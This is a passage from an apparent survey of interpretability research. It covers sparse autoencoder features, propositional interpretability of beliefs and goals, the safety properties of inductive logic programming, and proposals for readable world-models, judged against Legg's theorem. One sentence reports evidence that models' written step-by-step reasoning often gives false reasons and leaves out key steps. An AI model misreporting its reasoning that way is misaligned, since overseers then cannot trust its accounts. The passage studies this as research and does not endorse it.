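3. For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and reworded reasoning texts to keep their meaning but silence it.

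No feature passed every test, but many may still be readable under a different label. If a feature responds to the word "wait", a reader who knows this can predict well when it will activate, while a reader who has been told that it detects reasoning can't. Symbolic learners can also miss the intended concept, as Popper did when its rule for the trains ignored the order of the loads. But the text of a clause shows which conditions it tests, whereas the label of an SAE feature is a guess that somebody has to check.

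Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might prefer such words. They divide the activation into a fixed cue and a varied remainder:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for a word that occurs in most reasoning texts. The vector g stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. The SAE's training loss includes a penalty of λ for each unit of activation. In the simplest case, where the SAE has exactly the right directions, this penalty reduces every coefficient by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

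Suppose a and b are both 1, the remainder has 100 directions, and λ is 0.4, so every coefficient shrinks by 0.2, stopping at zero. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8. The remainder has the same total strength as the cue, but each of its coefficients is typically about 0.1, so about 95% of them become zero. The SAE preserves 64% of the cue's energy (its squared length) and about 1% of the remainder's. Ma and colleagues prove that the preserved share of the remainder's energy falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. They present this only as motivation for their experiments, because real reasoning may not be spread out at random and real SAEs don't start with the right directions.

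Their definition of a reasoning feature is strict because it requires a single feature to respond to reasoning in general, whatever the wording. A model could also represent reasoning through many features together, which these tests would not detect.

### SAE features as inputs to a classifier

If SAE features capture the concepts a model uses, they should make good columns for a classifier, much as clause bodies do in propositionalisation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page.

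For each text, Kantamneni and colleagues took the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) method turned these into features, kept the 16 or 128 that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. Five comparison methods, including logistic regression, used the original activations. For each task, the researchers chose the best method on one set of data and measured its accuracy on another. They did this first with only the five comparison methods, then with the SAE method added.

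The SAE method was the best candidate on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average result. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test with poor data, where readable features might help more because they limit what a classifier can learn. SAE features brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples, with as little as 5% of the examples in one class, or with up to half of the labels flipped. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, the SAE method often did worse than plain logistic regression.

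The labels did have some practical use. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". Of the classifier's eight features, one was labeled "mentions of living rooms" and another was labeled as being about materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were, and the researchers kept only the top one. On texts in another language, the classifier's chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one then rose by 2.4 percentage points. In a task about logical entailment, the gain was 5.2 points.

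Wu and co-workers found similar results in a second large comparison. Peng and colleagues report that it covered 500 concepts and that four simpler methods, including asking a language model directly, detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAE features at making a model talk about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

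### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In all of them, the researcher names a concept in advance and the method has to detect or produce it. A classifier that uses the original activation has an advantage there, because the SAE's version is incomplete. But a classifier for "basketball player" can't be used to find a concept that nobody has thought of.

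Peng and colleagues describe two studies that used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find concepts. In one, researchers looked for concepts that predict how much attention a news headline gets, and the SAE produced candidates such as protests, economic inequality and direct requests to the reader. In the other, researchers looked at the features that were active after a language model had written the first line of a poem, to see what it represented before it wrote the next.

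The distinction explains why the published results seem to conflict, but the discovered concepts still need testing. If a feature that predicts clicks is labelled "protests", researchers have to check that it responds to protests and not to a few words that often accompany them. An SAE can help discover concepts even if many of its labels are wrong, as long as researchers treat the labels as hypotheses and test them with other methods. Peng and colleagues also mention newer results in which SAEs compete with simple methods on known concepts, so this division of labour may not last.

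ILP systems can also invent concepts that the user didn't specify, but only by combining predicates that somebody supplied. An SAE trained on a large language model doesn't have this limit, because it starts from whatever the model has learned to represent.

### Does the model use the feature?

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested the effect of features instead of their labels. A language model finally gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's final weights shows which tokens' scores the feature raises most. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the top ten are words such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". This calculation needs no example texts or second model.

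Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few of them. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models are semantic. The exact share depends on thresholds they set by inspecting features, but the result suggests that many features can't be read simply as groups of related words. Some seem to influence where the next layer attends.

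To test whether semantic features have the predicted effect, the researchers took the text on which a feature was most active, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. As a control, they removed a feature of the same size that was active at the same place but had no coherent group of tokens. In 16 rounds with 100 features each, on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A change of 0.8 makes a token about 2.2 times more or less likely relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

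This is good evidence that these features affect what the model predicts. The result is less surprising than it looks, though, because the researchers chose semantic features with strong links to particular tokens and controls without such links. They also took the texts from the extreme end of each feature's range. The experiment provides little evidence about features whose label describes a situation, such as unsafe code, because no single token would show whether the label is right.

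### The two kinds of feature side by side

A logical rule that replaces a network needs no such experiment. For most other questions, both kinds of feature need evidence. No published study seems to have put logical features and SAE features through the same test, so an asterisk marks every cell of this table that lacks a like-for-like comparison:

| | Logical features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
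| Input data needed | Labelled examples and named facts, sometimes for only ten examples* | A trained network and a large amount of unlabelled data* |
| Largest model reached | As a replacement, 3.2 million rules learned from 339 million facts; as a description, the attention heads of GPT-2 small* | Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features* |
| Legibility | Students who had read a four-clause rule got 62–75% of the points* | New descriptions agreed with existing ones for up to 56% of clearly described features, as judged by a language model* |
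| Faithfulness | Exact if the rules are the model, partial if they describe a network* | Removing a semantic feature had a larger effect than removing a control in 88–100% of pairs* |
| Accuracy | Close to neural methods on large knowledge graphs, lower on photographs* | No average gain over simple classifiers on 113 text tasks* |
| Cost per feature | About five minutes for a student to read and answer questions on a first program* | One short prompt, once a model has been trained to write descriptions* |

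The asterisks matter most in the legibility row. Students predicted new cases from a rule, while a language model compared two descriptions of a feature, so the percentages measure different things. The students also read just one short program, and nobody has tested readers on a random sample of the millions of rules that large rule learners produce. In the scale row, a direct comparison would probably lead to the same conclusion, because researchers have described far larger networks with SAEs than with rules.

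The trains would suit a direct comparison of the two approaches. A language model could read written descriptions of trains and sort them into eastbound and westbound. One team would label the most active SAE features, and another would use an ILP system to learn a rule from the model's answers. Two groups of readers would then each study one description for the same length of time and predict the model's answers for new trains, including near misses. Switching off the features, or the parts of the network that correspond to the rule, would show which description matches how the model computes its answers.

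### From active features to beliefs and goals

If every feature in an SAE had a correct label, the labels would give a list of the concepts active at each moment. Chalmers argues that such a list would still leave out much of what people want to know. For example, if the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

Chalmers distinguishes between concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and propositions, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large", which can be true or false. A system can have different attitudes to the same proposition. It may treat the proposition as true, aim to make it true, assign it a probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. For example, believing that banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from having this as a goal. He calls the attempt to find out a system's attitudes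 propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim would be a "thought log". For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move wins with probability 0.8, and the resulting goal of making that move.

Whether AI systems have minds is a separate question. Chalmers allows for attitudes in a weaker sense, in which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

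An SAE can't have a feature for every proposition, because there are too many. With 1,000 people and 200 countries, the relation "lives in" alone gives 200,000 propositions. A model could instead use 1,200 features, one for each person and country, if it could also bind a person to a country. Researchers would then have to read the bindings as well as the features. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Feng and co-workers did this for a small artificial world. One probe recognised names, another recognised countries, and a third detected which name belonged with which country. Together, the probes produced statements such as `LivesIn(Greg, Italy)`.

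That statement is a literal in the sense of logic programming. Logical features therefore do better on the first half of the problem. A clause states which objects a relation connects and in which order, and it can contain a negation, so "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" would be different expressions. The tensor products that Zhang and McCoy found in language models are further evidence that networks link words to their roles in the way such expressions need.

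However, `lives_in(greg, italy)` looks the same whether a system believes it, wants it or is only considering it. In a program that people have written, engineers can tell which from where the expression is stored, because they designed the program that way. For example, a program treats the facts in its background knowledge as true, and a planning program keeps its goals in a separate list. A trained network has no such labelled places, so translating its activations into logic would give researchers a list of propositions without showing what the network does with them.

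Written reasoning may not solve this problem. Models that reason step by step often write out their goals and conclusions in plain sentences, but Chalmers cites evidence that these sentences often give false reasons for an answer and leave out important steps.

According to some philosophical theories of mental content, what a state represents depends on what normally causes it, while according to others it depends on what the state causes. Researchers who collect the inputs that activate a feature rely on the first idea, and those who switch a feature off rely on the second. Researchers studying a network that plays Othello used both. After probing for the state of the board, they changed the network's representation of one square from black to white, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is evidence of a belief-like representation, but the researchers had to know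 the true board to train the probe.

Goals are harder to check than beliefs, because there is no equivalent of the true board to compare them with. Chalmers starts from the principle that a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This suggests an experiment in which researchers make a proposition false in the system's surroundings. If the system believed the proposition, its representation should change to fit the new facts, but if the proposition was a goal, the representation should stay the same and the system should act to make it true again.

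## Arguments for and against replacing opaque models with symbolic ones

Because a trained network's beliefs and goals are hard to read, some researchers would prefer to replace it with a symbolic model. Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, examined whether this would make AI systems safer. They call a system safe if people have specified its goals correctly, it acts on those goals reliably, and people have good grounds for believing both. They compared ILP with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, on six properties: specification, verification, robustness, inductive bias, editing and transparency.

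### Six properties compared

An ILP user can state a requirement as a logical formula and add it to the background knowledge B. Leech and colleagues call a model M weakly consistent if B ∧ M ⊭ False, meaning that M doesn't contradict B. It is strongly consistent if adding the positive examples creates no contradiction either. Suppose B contains the requirement that no train carrying a barrel is eastbound, and also describes a train with a short closed car and a barrel. The rule "a train with a short closed car is eastbound" then contradicts B, so the learner must reject it. Most deep learning methods only add a penalty for breaking a requirement, because strict enforcement is impractical for networks with millions of parameters.

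This protection can fail if no train in B has both a short closed car and a barrel. The rule then contradicts nothing, so the learner may accept it, but the rule will break the requirement as soon as such a train arrives. Many requirements are also hard to write in logic. Leech and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully encode human values, which differ between people and depend on context.

Verifying the finished program can close the gap. To test whether M guarantees a property s, a verifier adds the negation of s to M and looks for a contradiction. Let s be "every train with a short closed car carrying a triangle is eastbound". Its negation describes a train that has such a car and isn't eastbound. The learned rule makes this train eastbound, which is a contradiction, so the property holds for all trains, including unseen ones. For the requirement about barrels, the verifier also needs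 a statement that the rules list every way to be eastbound. The verifier then finds no contradiction, so the rule allows an eastbound train with a barrel.

Leech and colleagues say that ILP programs are often easy to verify, although verification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. They report that complete methods could verify networks with thousands of nodes, and that incomplete methods, which sometimes give no answer, could handle about 100,000. Much of ILP's advantage probably comes from its programs being small, so it may not extend to a model with four million rules.

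By one definition, a learner is robust if similar data sets lead to similar models. Two data sets are similar if most hypotheses that fit one also fit the other, and two models are similar if they usually agree on randomly chosen inputs. Renaming predicates or repeating examples doesn't change what an ILP system learns, although reordering the examples can. Reversing a single label can change the result completely.

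Results from later systems qualify both findings. MaxSynth can often find the right rule even when many labels are reversed. ALBI, which uses a language model to write the clauses, needed more rounds when the predicates had coded names. ILP can therefore lose its robustness to renaming when a language model is part of the search.

Inductive bias is the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its examples. ILP users set much of it explicitly by choosing the language bias and how to score clauses. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but they have a poor understanding of why training arrives at one of the many solutions that fit the data. Leech and colleagues acknowledge that with ILP's greater control, users risk coding the answer by hand.

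People can edit a logic program by adding or deleting clauses, without rerunning the learner. Changing a network through further training gives little control over what else changes. However, an easy edit to a program can have a large effect. Removing a single rule severely degraded the compiled breast cancer model, for example. An edited program therefore needs as much testing as a new one.

On transparency, Leech and colleagues point out that people can read each clause of a learned program separately. People can in principle also follow the learning process, because each step is symbolic, such as dropping a literal, but this becomes impractical over thousands of steps. Leech and colleagues cite a study with 16 participants as evidence that people can use learned programs. The larger experiments with students support this for short programs, but in the Island Game a correct explanation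 made some players perform worse.

### Three reservations

Despite these advantages, Leech and colleagues had reservations about ILP. It works only on data that are already symbolic, performs far worse than deep learning on almost all tasks, and seems to lose most of its benefits when combined with deep learning.

Later work has weakened the first reservation. Combined systems now learn rules from pictures of cards, heart recordings and incident reports by having a neural network or language model extract the facts first. But Leech and colleagues also suspected that rules can't express most human concepts, which seem to depend on continuous features and on similarity to remembered examples. The combined systems leave such concepts to the network, so they don't show that rules can express them.

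Leech and colleagues noted that deep learning had outperformed ILP even in chemistry, one of ILP's early successes. They thought this might understate ILP's potential, since they counted about 130 ILP researchers worldwide and about 420 at a single deep learning laboratory. AnyBURL has since caught up with neural embeddings on very large knowledge graphs, but only with rule sets too long to read. Logic gate networks still lag behind ordinary neural networks on photographs. The reservation about performance therefore still holds for most tasks.

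The third has held up best, since a reasoning shortcut can make a proof about a combined system's rules untrustworthy. But such a system keeps some of ILP's benefits, because people can still read and edit its rules.

### Rules as specifications for other learners

Leech and colleagues suggest a role for ILP that doesn't require it to match deep learning. People often can't define safe behaviour, but they can give examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. An ILP system could turn these examples into rules. People would read and correct the rules, verify them where possible, and then pass them to a more powerful learner that accepts logical expressions, such as a graph neural network.

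Researchers have since built parts of this. World2Rules learned readable rules about danger on runways, though it didn't use them to train another model, and ILASP has learned reward machines for reinforcement-learning agents.

Leech and colleagues say that the rules would reach the second learner without loss. The text of the rules would, but the second learner may not follow them, especially if training only penalises violations. If the language has no predicate for an important danger, even a careful reader may not notice that the rules leave it out.

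### A readable world-model from any learning process

In ILP, both the search and its result are symbolic. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes to require this only of the result. Any learning process would do, as long as it produces a world-model, a general description of how the world works, in a language people can read. Ruthenis hopes to use the world-model to find ways of making advanced AI safe without first building an AI that acts on its own. Reading the world-model would still be hard, like working through a vast codebase and a textbook of new physics together.

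Ruthenis starts by citing human knowledge as proof that such a model is possible. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand complex systems by breaking them into parts, for example by dividing a body into organs, tissues and cells. Each step is simple for someone who understands the previous ones. Ruthenis infers that the world must have a structure that allows this.

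The next step is compression. In such a world, a higher-level description captures information that many lower-level parts share, and stating it once saves space. If H(X) is the average number of bits needed to describe X, and I(X; Y) is the information that X and Y share, then:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Suppose every car of a train has the owner's colour, which takes 3 bits to state, and its own shape, which takes 2. Describing ten cars separately takes 50 bits, but stating the colour once reduces this to 3 + 10 × 2 = 23. A program that compressed a large and varied data set as far as possible would therefore have to identify facts like the owner's colour. To make the program readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people already know, such as Python.

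Python may be a poor language for describing the world, so the compressor might first define a better one. Ruthenis expects that the shortest way to do this is a chain of small definitions, each built on earlier ones, much as an invented predicate for "parent" shortens the definition of a great-grandparent. A reader could trace an unfamiliar term back to plain Python and then work forwards again. A neural network written in Python would also be a symbolic program, but each of its weights would make the program longer.

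Ruthenis also argues that readability should add only a fixed amount to a program's length, because a program in one general-purpose language can run in any other with an interpreter of fixed length. But the program could still be unreadable even with the interpreter, which might be a short Python program for running neural networks, followed by billions of unexplained weights. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that a chain of definitions would be shorter than the weights.

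Ruthenis argues that earlier symbolic learners could have missed this structure even if the world has it, because a search that ends at a correct symbolic model needn't pass through better and better symbolic models. Searching directly among symbolic models is hard, and changes that make the search easier gradually turn the models into something like neural networks. ∂ILP is a small-scale example of a search that isn't symbolic throughout, since it adjusts continuous weights and can end with a logic program. Logic gate networks do this on a large scale, but the gates they end with are unreadable, so a symbolic output isn't enough to make a model readable.

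Nobody has built the compressor. Ruthenis points out that learning a concept requires many samples of it, but finding those samples in raw data requires knowing the concept. A commenter on the proposal objected that it needs a breakthrough in program induction, the study of how to learn programs from data. Ruthenis replied that a different approach can make a hard problem easy, as cars did for travelling at 120 km/h, which might once have seemed to need a revolution in horse breeding. The commenter then asked what the new approach would be, since program induction already uses neural networks and hierarchical concepts. Ruthenis had named several areas of theory, but offered to explain the details only in private.

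### Legg's theorem

Another commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and readable, and cited a theorem by Shane Legg. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg studies programs that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The theorem uses these definitions:

- A predictor p is a program that outputs 0 or 1 for every finite string of digits.
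- It learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct.
- The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity of a predictor, K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

Legg proves that there is a constant c such that, for every n, any predictor p that learns to predict all computable sequences of complexity at most n satisfies:

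K(p) > n − c

The proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what p predicts. If p always predicts 0, the sequence is 1111…, and if p first predicts 0 and then repeats the last digit, the sequence is 1010…. A program for this sequence needs only p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most slightly greater than K(p). But p gets every digit wrong, so if p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n. K(p) must therefore be at least about n.

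The theorem holds even with unlimited computing time and data. It doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that combines the predictions of all computable hypotheses, because no computer can carry it out. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if it converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns, and Legg's construction shows that no computable predictor can do this.

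The theorem rules out a short program that can learn every pattern up to a much greater complexity than its own, but a short program can still learn many complex patterns. For example, a program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s. Legg also describes a small, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The patterns that require long predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute, and may not occur in the real world.

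This small predictor is useless in practice, because its hundredth prediction would require running about 2¹⁰¹ programs for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps each. Legg points out that similar theorems hold for measures of complexity that include computing time. Powerful predictors that run at a practical speed may therefore still have to be long.

Ruthenis accepts that a powerful world-model would be long, but replies that length doesn't make it unreadable. Wikipedia is far too long for anyone to hold in their head, yet people can use it by looking up only the parts they need. This is a good answer to the theorem, which concerns a program's length and not its organisation. But people wrote Wikipedia for other people to read one article at a time, so the example doesn't show that a program selected for shortness would also divide into readable parts.

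Legg also proves a limit on what can be proved about such predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express claims about what predictors learn, there is a number m such that, for n above m, the system can't prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences up to complexity n. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, the length of a very short program. People can still verify narrower properties, such as the requirement about trains with barrels.

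### Whether the shortest description would be readable

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) uses Legg's theorem to support a broader suspicion that intelligent programs may start out simple but become complex as they learn. For example, a language model's training procedure is fairly short, but the trained model is enormously complicated. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) argues similarly from facts such as "tires are usually black". If programmers wrote all such facts into the source code, with every exception for other colours and muddy tires, the code would be too long for anyone to understand. Both arguments are about size, so Ruthenis could give the same reply to them as to Legg's theorem.

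Wyeth also raises a harder objection to answer, that a maximally compressed object looks like random noise because any visible regularity would allow further compression. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code similarly produce code full of tricks that save a few characters and confuse readers. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes to reduce it with practical adjustments. The students' trouble with the short recursive program for "ancestor" suggests that even tiny programs can have this problem. The compressor would therefore have to be rewarded for readability as well as shortness, and Ruthenis doesn't say how to measure readability.

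The shortest description might also leave out higher-level concepts. A commenter on Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* (2025) pointed out that simple laws of physics and a starting state might generate the entire history of the universe. Adding cells or governments to this description would only make it longer.

Ruthenis agreed that this was a problem and suggested that describing the starting state might take a lot of information. In a system that doubles a number at every step and keeps only the part after the decimal point, any error in the starting number also doubles at every step, so predicting 100 steps ahead takes about 100 extra bits of precision. If the universe behaves like this, the description of its starting state grows with the length of history it must cover, and describing later high-level events could be a shorter way to supply the same information.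 Ruthenis calls this reasoning "pretty raw". Another answer from the same discussion is to limit the memory that the description may use, which would rule out simulating every particle. This answer seems more relevant to a compressor that has to run on real computers.

### Whether people can read their own knowledge

The proposal's assumption that people can read their own world-models is also open to doubt. One commenter called it "very false" and gave riding a bicycle and touch typing as counterexamples. If people could read what they know about using one hand, they should find it much easier to do the same task with the other. Nearly everyone can produce grammatical sentences, but schools have to teach the rules of grammar explicitly.

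*Limits to Legibility* uses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to illustrate the difference between reasoning that can be laid out in steps and judgments that are hard to explain. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, which it could present as a sequence of board positions. But it also relies on a neural network's estimate of how promising each position is. That estimate reflects a huge number of past games and is very hard to explain. Human reasoning also combines steps that people can write down with intuitions that they can't.

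Ruthenis replies that people can still retrieve and reason with concepts such as "cat" and "tree", and that what they consciously know includes all of science and technology. An external model that people understood equally well would be very valuable, even if some of its concepts had no full definition.

The commenter accepted that such a model would provide a lot of new knowledge but gave two reasons for doubt. First, science is a collective effort, so researchers have to share results in a form others can follow, but the individual steps that produce those results often depend on a researcher's taste. Second, the model would have to be useful enough to compete with opaque AI. The commenter guessed, with great uncertainty, that an equally readable version of a future "GPT-10" would be only about as useful as a "GPT-6".

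That figure is only a guess, but the first objection reveals a weakness in the existence proof. Human knowledge shows that a large body of readable concepts is possible, but not that those concepts would work as well without the unreadable skills people use to recognise a cat or choose a promising experiment.
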